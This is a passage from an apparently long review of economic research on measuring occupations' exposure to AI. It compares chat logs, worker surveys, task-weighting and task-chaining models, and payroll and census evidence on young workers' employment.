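Yin and Ogut treat the estimates before and after reweighting, −0.14 and −0.01, as the two ends of a range that contains the true effect. Reweighting adjusts which occupations appear in the logs, but it does not correct a second distortion, which is that the tasks people bring to Claude may not be typical of their occupation. They therefore have to assume that this second distortion biases the estimate in the same direction as the first and does not reverse the order of the two estimates. They find this assumption plausible because early users probably choose the most rewarding tasks, but no existing data can test it.

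Even if the assumption holds, it does not seem to guarantee that the true effect lies within the range. Suppose that the true effect is −0.05, that the mix of occupations adds −0.06 and that the mix of tasks adds −0.03. The original estimate would be −0.14 and the reweighted one −0.08, so the true effect would lie outside the range. For it to lie inside, the error remaining after reweighting would have to be positive, as it is when random noise pulls a negative estimate towards zero.

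Yin and Ogut also give conflicting results on whether exposed occupations were already on a different path before 2023. They find no such difference for any of seven measures in one set of tests, but find one for six of ten in another. If the paths did differ, these regressions cannot isolate the effect of AI, whichever logs they use. The comparison does show that an occupation's exposure score can change with the platform that supplies the chat logs, so researchers who use such a score should check their results against a second platform.

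### Asking workers instead

Unlike chat logs, surveys can include people who do not use AI. Bick and colleagues added questions about AI tasks to the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 with about 5,000 respondents in each round. In four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, they asked workers for their occupation and showed them its ten most important detailed work activities from O*NET. Workers ticked the activities they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

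These answers give an adoption rate for each activity, meaning the share of people doing it who use AI for it. A log can't provide this rate, because the number of conversations about a task depends on three things:

conversations = people doing the task × share using AI for it × conversations each user needs

Suppose 1,000 people do each of two tasks, and 300 of them use AI for each task. If the first task takes one conversation per person and the second takes ten, the logs will contain 300 conversations about the first and 3,000 about the second, although adoption is 30% for both.

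Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with published data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, using the same 332 activities for each source. For the survey, they counted each case of a worker using AI for an activity, then calculated each activity's share of the total.

| Source | Share of AI use in its ten largest activities | Correlation with the worker survey |
|---|---|---|
| Worker survey | 22% | – |
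| Claude | 46% | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT | 53% | 0.11 |
| Copilot | 61% | 0.10 |

The platforms also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.08 to 0.38. Agreement is better when only the rank order of activities is compared, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the platforms. Much of the disagreement comes from a few activities that make up a very large share of the chats.

Bick and colleagues trace this partly to the way classifiers work. O*NET's activities combine an action with its purpose, but a classifier can usually identify the action and not the user's job. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a paper, the right match is "Research topics in area of expertise". The classifier may well assign the chat to "Analyze data to identify trends", which O*NET does not list for economics professors. In the ChatGPT data, more than 15% of chats fall under editing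 written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Other workers edit too, but as part of writing a report or a legal brief. Reweighting the logs by occupation cannot fix this, because the classifier has already assigned the chats to the wrong occupations.

The survey also differs from Anthropic's ranking on some of the most exposed occupations. About 81% of programmers said they used AI at work, which fits their 75% coverage. But only 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers did, although Anthropic ranks both among the most exposed. Coverage is a share of a job's tasks, while the survey gives a share of workers. Even so, a data entry keyer is unlikely to use AI at work, despite the job's 67% coverage.

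One possible explanation is that companies use Claude for this work through their own software. Massenkoff and McCrory say that customer service tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. If an employer's chatbot answers the easy questions, a representative who handles only the difficult ones can truthfully say in a survey that they do not use AI. In that case, the logs would be better evidence than the survey that AI does the work, though neither would show whether the employer needs fewer people.

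The survey also shows where theoretical exposure fails to predict use. Based on the 2023 ratings, with software counted in full, one would expect 54% of receptionists to use AI, but only 7.6% did. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data, rigid procedures or a lack of technical skills may hold clerical workers back. Differences between workers matter more than differences between tasks. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the worker's identity together explain 44%.

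Yin and Ogut ran the same comparison with official job projections, using an earlier release of the survey's occupation figures. Projected growth over the decade was 1.67 points higher for each standard deviation increase in reported AI use. With Anthropic's measure, it was 0.70 points lower. It was 1.50 points lower with Copilot's score and 1.74 points higher with ChatGPT conversation shares, though those shares were available only for broad occupational groups. Massenkoff and McCrory's validation therefore depends on the measure they chose.

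The survey's respondents come from a commercial online panel, not a random sample. However, Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, and the results on hours, earnings and industries are close to official ones. The survey covers only ten activities per occupation, and respondents may not notice AI built into software they already use. It also takes its activities from O*NET, so it shares any gaps in that list.

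### Why a displaced worker vanishes from the logs

Yin and Ogut point out that conversations come only from workers and tasks that remain on the platform. Suppose each of an agency's ten translators has 20 work conversations a week with Claude, or 200 in total. The agency finds that six people can now do all the work and dismisses the other four. If the remaining six use Claude as before, the logs will contain 120 conversations a week, so measured use of AI in translation will have fallen by 40% because AI made four translators unnecessary.

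The agency might instead send its documents to Claude through the API. Translation traffic could then rise, and more of it would count as automation, so the occupation's observed exposure might go up. But the logs would look the same if the agency had kept all ten translators and taken on more customers. If it bought another company's translation system, its use of Claude for translation could drop to zero, and Anthropic's data would show less exposure.

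The four former translators may still use Claude. One who now drives a delivery van might ask about routes, and another might ask for help with job applications. The Index would match these conversations to other tasks or drop them, without linking them to the lost jobs. The worker survey would miss the job losses too, because respondents describe the tasks of their current job. The van driver would answer questions about driving, and somebody without a job would have no tasks to report.

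This is why Massenkoff and McCrory had to look outside Anthropic's data for job losses. The Current Population Survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, so it can still count an unemployed translator as a translator. It cannot do this for a graduate who would have become a translator if the agency had still been hiring, because many new entrants have no previous occupation to report and some leave the labour force without ever being counted as unemployed.

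## Whether task scores can be added up to a job

The weighted average of a job's task scores would equal the fraction of the working week AI saves if the weights were shares of working time, each score were the fraction of that task's time AI saves, and using AI for one task left the others unchanged. We can't safely assume that the weights are shares of working time or that the tasks are independent.

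### How much of the week each task takes

O*NET asks workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, use the answers to estimate each task's share of working time. They first convert each answer into the number of times a year the task is done.

| Worker's answer | Occasions a year |
|---|---|
| Task not part of the job | 0 |
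| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

Suppose that 80% of legal secretaries draft letters, half of them daily (counted as 260 times a year) and half more than weekly (counted as 104). The average across the occupation is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year. Dividing that by the total for all the occupation's tasks gives the share for drafting letters.

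The method treats every occasion of a task as equally long. If a bookkeeper replies to customers several times a day (780 times a year) and prepares accounts twice a month (24 times a year), the method counts replies as 97% of the work. But if a reply takes ten minutes and a set of accounts takes eight hours, replies take 130 hours a year and accounts take 192, so replies are 40% of the work. If AI could speed up only the replies, the bookkeeper's exposure score would be 0.97 with tasks weighted by frequency and 0.40 with tasks weighted by time.

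Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that they may give too little weight to rare tasks that take long stretches of concentration. They rely on the fact that frequency varies enormously between tasks, but so does duration.

Their estimated task shares still improve on equal weights. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so any three would make up about 16% of the job if all were weighted equally. They estimate that the top three make up 31% on average. Their measure of occupational specialisation also predicts higher wages, while measures based on other common weightings do not. This suggests the shares contain real information, though it does not check them against the hours workers spend on each task.

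The total also depends on whether the researcher adds up employment or wages. Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks exposed through software built on a language model account for 42% of American employment but 52% of the wage bill, because better-paid people do more of these tasks.

### Why neighbouring steps differ from scattered ones

Accurate time shares would not make the tasks independent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which must be completed. A worker can do a step by hand or give it to AI, checking the result and retrying until it is right. If one attempt takes t minutes to prompt and check, and succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q minutes on average.

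The worker can also give AI several neighbouring steps at once and check only the last result. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. A data scientist might ask AI to fetch some data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report. The average time for a chain is

time to check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each added step makes the whole chain more likely to fail, but needs no checking of its own.

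Two hypothetical jobs each have six steps, and each step takes an hour by hand. In each job, AI can do three of the steps. Each attempt takes 20 minutes to prompt and check and succeeds 80% of the time, so a step takes 25 minutes on average. That is less than half an hour, so the step would count as exposed under the 2023 rubric. On the other three steps, AI succeeds only one time in ten, so the worker does them by hand. Both jobs have an exposure score of 0.5.

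| | Exposed steps scattered | Exposed steps adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 360 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Exposed steps with AI | 3 × 25 = 75 minutes | 20 ÷ 0.8³ = 39 minutes |
| Other steps | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Total with AI | 255 minutes | 219 minutes |
| Time saved | 29% | 39% |

The advantage depends on the assumption that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. That is doubtful for the data scientist, who may have to reopen the data to check whether the report is right. If checking the chain in the example took 40 minutes instead of 20, the three exposed steps would take 78 minutes, slightly longer than doing them separately.

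The order of steps can even decide whether a worker uses AI. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a step takes 8 units of time by hand and 8.6 with AI, so nobody would use AI for it alone. If two such steps are adjacent, doing both in an AI chain takes 12.2 units instead of 16. If the job also has two harder steps, it takes 28 units in total when the easy steps are separated and 24.2 when they are adjacent.

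AI may also end up doing steps that it does badly. Suppose a step takes 6 units of time by hand and AI succeeds at it in only 30% of attempts. The step falls between a long one that AI does very reliably and a short one that it does fairly reliably. Handing all three to AI takes 15.6 units on average, against 35.4 if the worker chooses the quicker method for each step separately. The middle step would get an exposure score of zero, so averaging scores can understate what AI will do as well as overstate it.

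Chains also make it risky to extrapolate from a score. Demirer and colleagues give a two-step example in which the AI's quality is measured by its success rate on the easier step. Below 50%, the worker does both steps by hand, which takes 14 units of time. Between 50% and about 92%, the worker uses AI for the easier step, and the time falls gradually to about 10.3 units. Above 92%, a chain of both steps becomes worthwhile, and the time falls to 4 units as the success rate reaches 100%. Improvement from 92% to 100% therefore saves more time than improvement from 50% to 92%.

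Over a longer period, an employer can also redraw the boundaries between jobs, which exposure scores treat as fixed. In the model, a job's wage bill is the skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes, including time spent handing work over to the next person. A professor wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay, for example, because finding and briefing somebody lower-paid in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved. AI can reduce both the skill that tasks require and the time that handovers take. These changes can have opposite effects, so the model does not predict whether jobs become broader or narrower.

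### Looking for chains in O*NET

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with the human exposure labels from 2023 and Anthropic's data on Claude conversations. Their sample has 872 occupations and 17,925 task records. They counted a task as exposed if it was labelled E1 or E2, and as done by AI if Claude conversations matched it, as they did for 13% of the records. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in order.

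Tasks done by AI tended to come in runs of consecutive tasks. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, clearly longer than when the researchers shuffled the task order 1,000 times. A task was also about 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task just before or after it was. This figure fell to 4 to 6 points when they compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity. Tasks two places away made no significant difference in these comparisons.

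The researchers also expected occupations to use AI for fewer of their exposed tasks when those tasks were scattered. An earlier version of the paper reported this effect, but in the revised version it is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero across O*NET occupations. The effect does appear in a second sample of 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had recorded in order. Among processes with the same share of exposed steps, a one standard deviation increase in scattering was associated with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less use of AI.

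Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears where the order of the steps is known, but not where it was estimated with a model. That is plausible, but the second sample also has a weakness. The researchers had no exposure or usage data for its business processes, so they gave each step the labels of the O*NET task closest to it in meaning. Only 4% of the steps then counted as done by AI.

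The runs could also have a simpler explanation. O*NET contains many near-identical tasks, which the software that sorts Claude conversations has trouble telling apart. If GPT-5-mini placed similar tasks next to each other, they would often be labelled alike even though nobody had handed them to AI together. The business processes do not rule this out, because neighbouring steps with similar wording can match the same O*NET task. Settling the matter would require logs that show one task's output going straight into the next, which the published totals do not include.

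The order is moderately stable. Ten differently worded prompts gave orders with an average rank correlation of 0.6, and the main results hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the tasks that workers do often, the runs were longer than the shuffled average in eleven of twelve samples, but clearly longer in only four.

### What workers do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so the quality of each task affects the value of all the others. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the rest of the shuttle worked. In the model, when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

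Suppose a worker divides six hours equally between three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the product of the three qualities. The value is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two, and the value rises to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. A machine that did the task half as well would still raise the value to 3 × 3 × 1 = 9.

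Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices which add up task scores will overstate displacement in such jobs. They argue that the remaining bottleneck tasks determine the effect, and that workers' income can rise because automation makes those tasks more valuable. But this conclusion depends on demand for the extra output. In the example, the exposure score is one third, and output per worker rises to 2.25 times its earlier level. If customers wanted no more than before, the firm could manage with 44% of its staff, a much larger cut than one third.

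EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses the same uncertainty using a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the last tenth of a job could expand to fill the day. If 90% of lawyers' work were automated, they might do far more of the remaining 10%, or there might be less work for lawyers.

Workers may also keep doing tasks that AI could take over. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, points out that doing one task can make people better at related ones. For example, a lawyer who reads contracts may negotiate better, and so may keep reading some of them. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore changes output little, while automating the rest changes it more.

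There is some evidence that workers move their time to other tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used LinkedIn profiles and job adverts to study American public companies from 2014 to 2023. They found about 500,000 positions in which people described building AI applications, and used software to compare each application with O*NET's tasks. This gave each occupation a separate exposure score in each firm, so accountants at a bank and at a supermarket chain could have different scores. When a task's exposure in a firm rose by one standard deviation, demand for the related skills in that firm's adverts fell by 2% relative to other skills.

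The researchers then calculated the average exposure of each occupation's tasks in each firm, and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks. Two occupations can both average 0.3 if one has three tasks at 0.3 each, and the other has one task at 0.9 and two at zero. In the second occupation, workers can move their time to the two unaffected tasks.

Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways. To reduce this problem, Hampole and colleagues used the fact that some firms had long hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made it cheaper for those firms to adopt AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. If both increased by that much, the share would fall by roughly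 half as much as the increase in average exposure alone implies.

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to older technology. Automatic switching replaced most of what telephone operators did, and demand for operators collapsed. A tool that files an economist's expense claims affects a small part of the job and may even increase demand for economists.

The Hampole study mostly predates generative AI, and its data cover office workers much better than others. The effect sizes it found may therefore not apply to chatbots, which can help with many of a job's tasks at once and might leave workers fewer unaffected tasks to move to. The study is still good evidence against relying on a job's average score alone, because the concentration of AI exposure in particular tasks had a separate effect.

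### How demand can reverse the sign

Automation also lowers costs, which Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, calls its productivity effect. This effect can outweigh the hours saved if demand is elastic enough. Suppose that AI cuts both the hours needed for each unit of output and its price by 30%. With a constant elasticity of demand ε, sales rise to 0.7^(−ε) times their old level, so employment becomes

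0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1−ε)

of what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5 employment falls by 16%, and with an elasticity of 2 it rises by 43%. The exposure score would be the same in both cases.

Prices may fall by a smaller percentage than hours. If wages are half of a firm's costs and its other costs stay the same, a 30% cut in hours lowers the cost of each unit by only 15%.

| Elasticity of demand | Employment if price falls 30% | Employment if price falls 15% |
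|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −24% |
| 1 | 0% | −18% |
| 2 | +43% | −3% |

Demand must then be considerably more elastic, with an elasticity of about 2.2, for employment to stop falling. Forecasting an occupation's employment therefore requires knowing its share of costs, how much competition its employers face and how their customers respond to price changes, none of which O*NET records.

According to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the effect on a job depends on how many tasks it contains as well as on the elasticity of demand. Truck driving and warehouse work consist of few tasks, so if machines learn to do the main one, workers have little else to move to. By this reasoning, these jobs deserve much more concern than they get in discussions of AI.

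### What averages are still good for

Demirer and colleagues also provide the best evidence for using simple averages. In their O*NET sample, occupations with a larger share of exposed tasks had a larger share of tasks done by AI, whichever occupations the researchers compared. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with an increase of 0.39 to 0.49 standard deviations in use, and the researchers found no further link between use and how the tasks were arranged. A simple average therefore seems to work reasonably well for ranking occupations by how much people are likely to use AI in them.

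Critics of averaging task scores also need a task list. Demirer and colleagues needed O*NET to look for chains, and Hampole and colleagues needed to know which tasks make up a job to measure concentration. EIG considers task-level analysis the right place to start, and objects only to treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the exposed tasks one by one. A task list could include much of the missing information, such as how long each task takes and which tasks come before and after it.

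The defence is weaker if the aim is to rank occupations by likely job losses. Hampole and colleagues estimate that AI exposure accounts for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed, even when they measure exposure separately for each firm and account for firms' growth. Some jobs that would rank as safe by exposure also lost share. Food preparation and serving workers had hardly any exposed tasks, but their share of employment fell because their employers were less likely to adopt AI and grew more slowly than firms that did.

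## Testing exposure scores against employment records

Economists rated occupations by their vulnerability long before chatbots existed, and two well-known examples are now old enough to check. In 2007 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, estimated that companies could move 22 to 29% of American jobs abroad within a decade or two. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate ten years later. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of American employment at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, then used a statistical model and O*NET ratings to extend those judgements to 702. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel checked occupations often described as at risk from automation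 and found little sign that job losses had sped up or broken with earlier trends.

These outcomes show that an occupation can score high for many years without shrinking. They do not prove that the ratings were wrong, because both estimates described what was technically possible. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs firms would automate, and the two decades they considered run until 2033. For generative AI, economists can now use payroll data to compare scores with employment every month.

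### The ADP payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known test of exposure scores since ChatGPT, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first published it in August 2025. Their latest version (2026) follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

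ADP gives each job title an SOC code, and the economists use a crosswalk to attach GPT-4's 2023 β score to that code. They then rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups, from least to most exposed. About 30% of employees have no recorded job title, so the economists fill in the titles they can from those employees' other records.

They find no sign of widespread job losses. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed group by about 4%. The exception is people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

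0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss.

A relative measure like this can count the same person twice. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would have entered exposed jobs take other jobs instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 workers, and the shortfall is 18%, although nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample this effect is probably small, since young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew about as fast as older workers' did. But the sample underrepresents shops and restaurants, where some of these young people go.

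Hiring slowed more in highly exposed occupations than elsewhere. Departures do not explain the employment gap, because young workers became less likely to leave their jobs and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Comparing workers inside the same firm

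The gap might reflect the kinds of firm that employ exposed young people. If software companies stopped hiring because borrowing became expensive, young programmers would suffer whatever AI could do. So the economists also estimated a model that compares exposure groups within each firm:

ln E(n) = (firm × month) + (firm × exposure group) + (exposure group × month)

Here n is the number of people of a given age whom a firm employs in one exposure group in one month. The first term absorbs anything that changes all the firm's groups in the same proportion. The second allows for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and the third is the effect of interest. Suppose a firm cuts young staff in exposed jobs from 100 to 80, and in its least exposed jobs from 50 to 45. The first term absorbs the 10% cut common to both groups, and the third gives the remaining effect as 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89, an 11% relative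 fall.

In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used this model to estimate their widely quoted 16% relative fall in employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations. They also gave the estimate as 15 log points, which is a fall of about 14%. The August 2026 version leads with the simple 19% gap instead. This doesn't mean that the fall has grown from 16% to 19%, because the two figures come from different measures, which have moved in opposite directions.

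| Data up to | Shortfall without firm controls | Most exposed group, with firm controls |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15% | −11.7 log points |
| September 2025 | – | −15 log points |
| June 2026 | 19% | −6.8 log points |

The last estimate in the table uses looser rules about which firms to include. Under the August 2025 rules, it is −5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant. For the second most exposed group, the same rules give −12.8 log points, slightly more negative than the −10.5 of a year earlier. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say these estimates are sensitive to changes in how they prepared the data, which included improving the crosswalk between ADP's job codes and the exposure scores and filling in missing occupations. It is uncomfortable that better matching of jobs to scores weakened the result for the jobs with the highest scores.

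The firm controls may also remove part of AI's effect. If a copywriting agency's clients turn to chatbots and the agency shrinks evenly, the model attributes the loss to a firm-specific shock. The controlled estimate could therefore be too small, while the simple gap could be too large.

### Automating and augmenting uses

The economists also tested whether the type of AI use matters. In one regression, they included each occupation's overall Claude use and the shares of its Claude conversations that the Anthropic Economic Index labels automation and augmentation. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30. Augmentation had no significant effect for young workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Later releases of the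 Index gave similar results.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment. It is stronger evidence than the overall gap, because a general slump in office work would not obviously follow a distinction between styles of conversation. Random labelling errors would also tend to blur such a pattern rather than create it. But the labels have a systematic weakness, because sending an error message back to Claude counts as automation. Programming may therefore score high on automation because code produces error messages. The regression also has no controls for education or remote work.

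### Interest rates, the technology slump and timing

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) makes the fullest case against an AI explanation, though both economists work at Google, which has an obvious interest in the question. They use 238 million American job adverts and the same exposure scores as the ADP study. Adverts for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then dropped sharply. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest interest rate rises in forty years, and ChatGPT did not come out until November.

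They also doubt that firms could have acted so fast. Almost half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had let firms build the model behind ChatGPT into their own software only since March, and the business version of ChatGPT arrived in August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. Firms could have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work later, but that effect of expectations would not depend on what the chatbot could do in 2022.

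A general hiring freeze can reduce employment most among the youngest workers, even if it isn't aimed at them. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires and dismisses nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22 to 25 band loses one of its four year groups, a fall of 25%. The older bands stay level because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with a general freeze, adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

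Any lasting fall in hiring would concentrate the gap among the young, which weakens one of the arguments for an AI effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates, education and remote work would not predict that concentration. Still, a single hiring freeze in 2022 cannot explain the gap in 2026. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 18 to 21 in mid-2022, so nearly everyone firms failed to hire then is now too old to be in the group. Hiring into exposed jobs must have stayed weak. The economists also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, where fewer people start work at 22 or later.

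Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues to argue that workers in easily automated tasks suffer most when interest rates rise. In their February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the same study's data on occupations and found that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. But the data come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rises affected software and finance.

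*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, provides a separate check using records that match employees to employers by state and industry, and so do not depend on who uses ADP. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of lower hiring. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, but Tucker did not find that it explained the sudden drop in hires.

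In their reply to critics on timing, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that with firm-level controls, the fall in young people's employment becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes probably account for at least part of the earlier decline. A start in 2024 also fits better with the slow pace at which businesses have adopted AI.

The technology slump appears to explain little of the result. Many software companies had overhired during the pandemic, and a 2022 tax change stopped firms from deducting software development costs all at once. But the result barely changed when the economists dropped computing occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they dropped technology firms.

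### Education, remote work and earlier trends

To test the alternatives more formally, the economists estimated how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, then added controls for other features of the occupations.

| Control added | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
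| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Controlling for education halves the estimate. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021, the estimate falls from −19.3 to −5.9 points and is no longer significant. One reason for the control is that the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But education might also be why AI affects these jobs, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books. If so, the control removes part of AI's effect. These explanations can't be separated with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

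Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. They used online professional profiles and job adverts, and coded seniority by role. The ADP team ran the same model on payroll data, using age to measure seniority. In their results, the AI effect grew when they added remote work to the model, and the effect of remote work shrank.

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was also unsteady before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office workers could work from home while restaurants closed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. This further fall is good evidence against a simple return to normal, but it does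 not rule out lasting changes such as remote work as a cause.

### What other records show

The payroll result is much weaker in official household data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Changes in the Census Bureau's population weights explain roughly half of that figure, but the disagreement is still a reason not to apply the 19% to the whole economy.

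*AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, tested five exposure measures against the Current Population Survey. On its main measure, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force more often or moving to less exposed occupations. Exposed young workers and recent graduates did no worse than less exposed ones.

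The other four measures gave broadly similar results. The two that used language models to judge the tasks, including GPT-4's 2023 ratings, showed unemployment rising by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among exposed workers. The differences are small, but they show that the choice of score can determine whether a researcher finds any effect.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same survey and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked AI models what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at five stages of its development, from machine learning before ChatGPT to agents. Then they compared the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25. Occupations whose exposure rose more had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Their exposure score and their comparison both differ from Eckhardt and Goldschlag's, so it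 is hard to say which produced the disagreement. The survey also isn't designed to represent single occupations, and small samples make results at that level noisy.

There is less dispute about the economy as a whole. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Yale Budget Lab found no break in the overall trend of US employment after ChatGPT's release. Massenkoff and McCrory did not find an effect on unemployment, and the ADP economists found no widespread displacement.

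In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes the estimated effect of AI adoption on both as "a precise and stubborn zero". Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or destroy jobs at a different rate from other workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard did find a decline in early-career employment, as in America, but after comparing adopters with others they did not attribute it to AI.

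Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation has a large advantage over comparing occupations by exposure score. A slump in programming affects programmers who use chatbots and those who don't, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI. This design needs exposure scores only to choose the occupations. Its weakness is that people and firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms adopt first, their growth could hide losses. Workers may also suffer because a competitor adopts AI, and the comparison would then understate the harm. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover chatbots but not the agents that firms have used since.

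### Following graduates by what they studied

Payroll and household data classify people by the job they have, which is a problem if AI mainly affects whom firms hire. For example, an accounting graduate who works in a café counts as a café worker. Three economists avoided this problem by classifying people by their degree subject.

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating into Disruption*, first worked out which occupations each subject's recent graduates had entered before ChatGPT, and then averaged the exposure scores of those occupations. Suppose that half of a subject's graduates became programmers (score 0.8), 30% became office managers (0.5) and 20% became shop assistants (0.1). The subject's exposure is

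(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.57

The economists ranked subjects from least to most exposed, divided them into ten groups and kept the groups fixed. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed subjects, and nursing and education are among the least. They then linked university records to employment and earnings records, which cover graduates whatever industry they enter.

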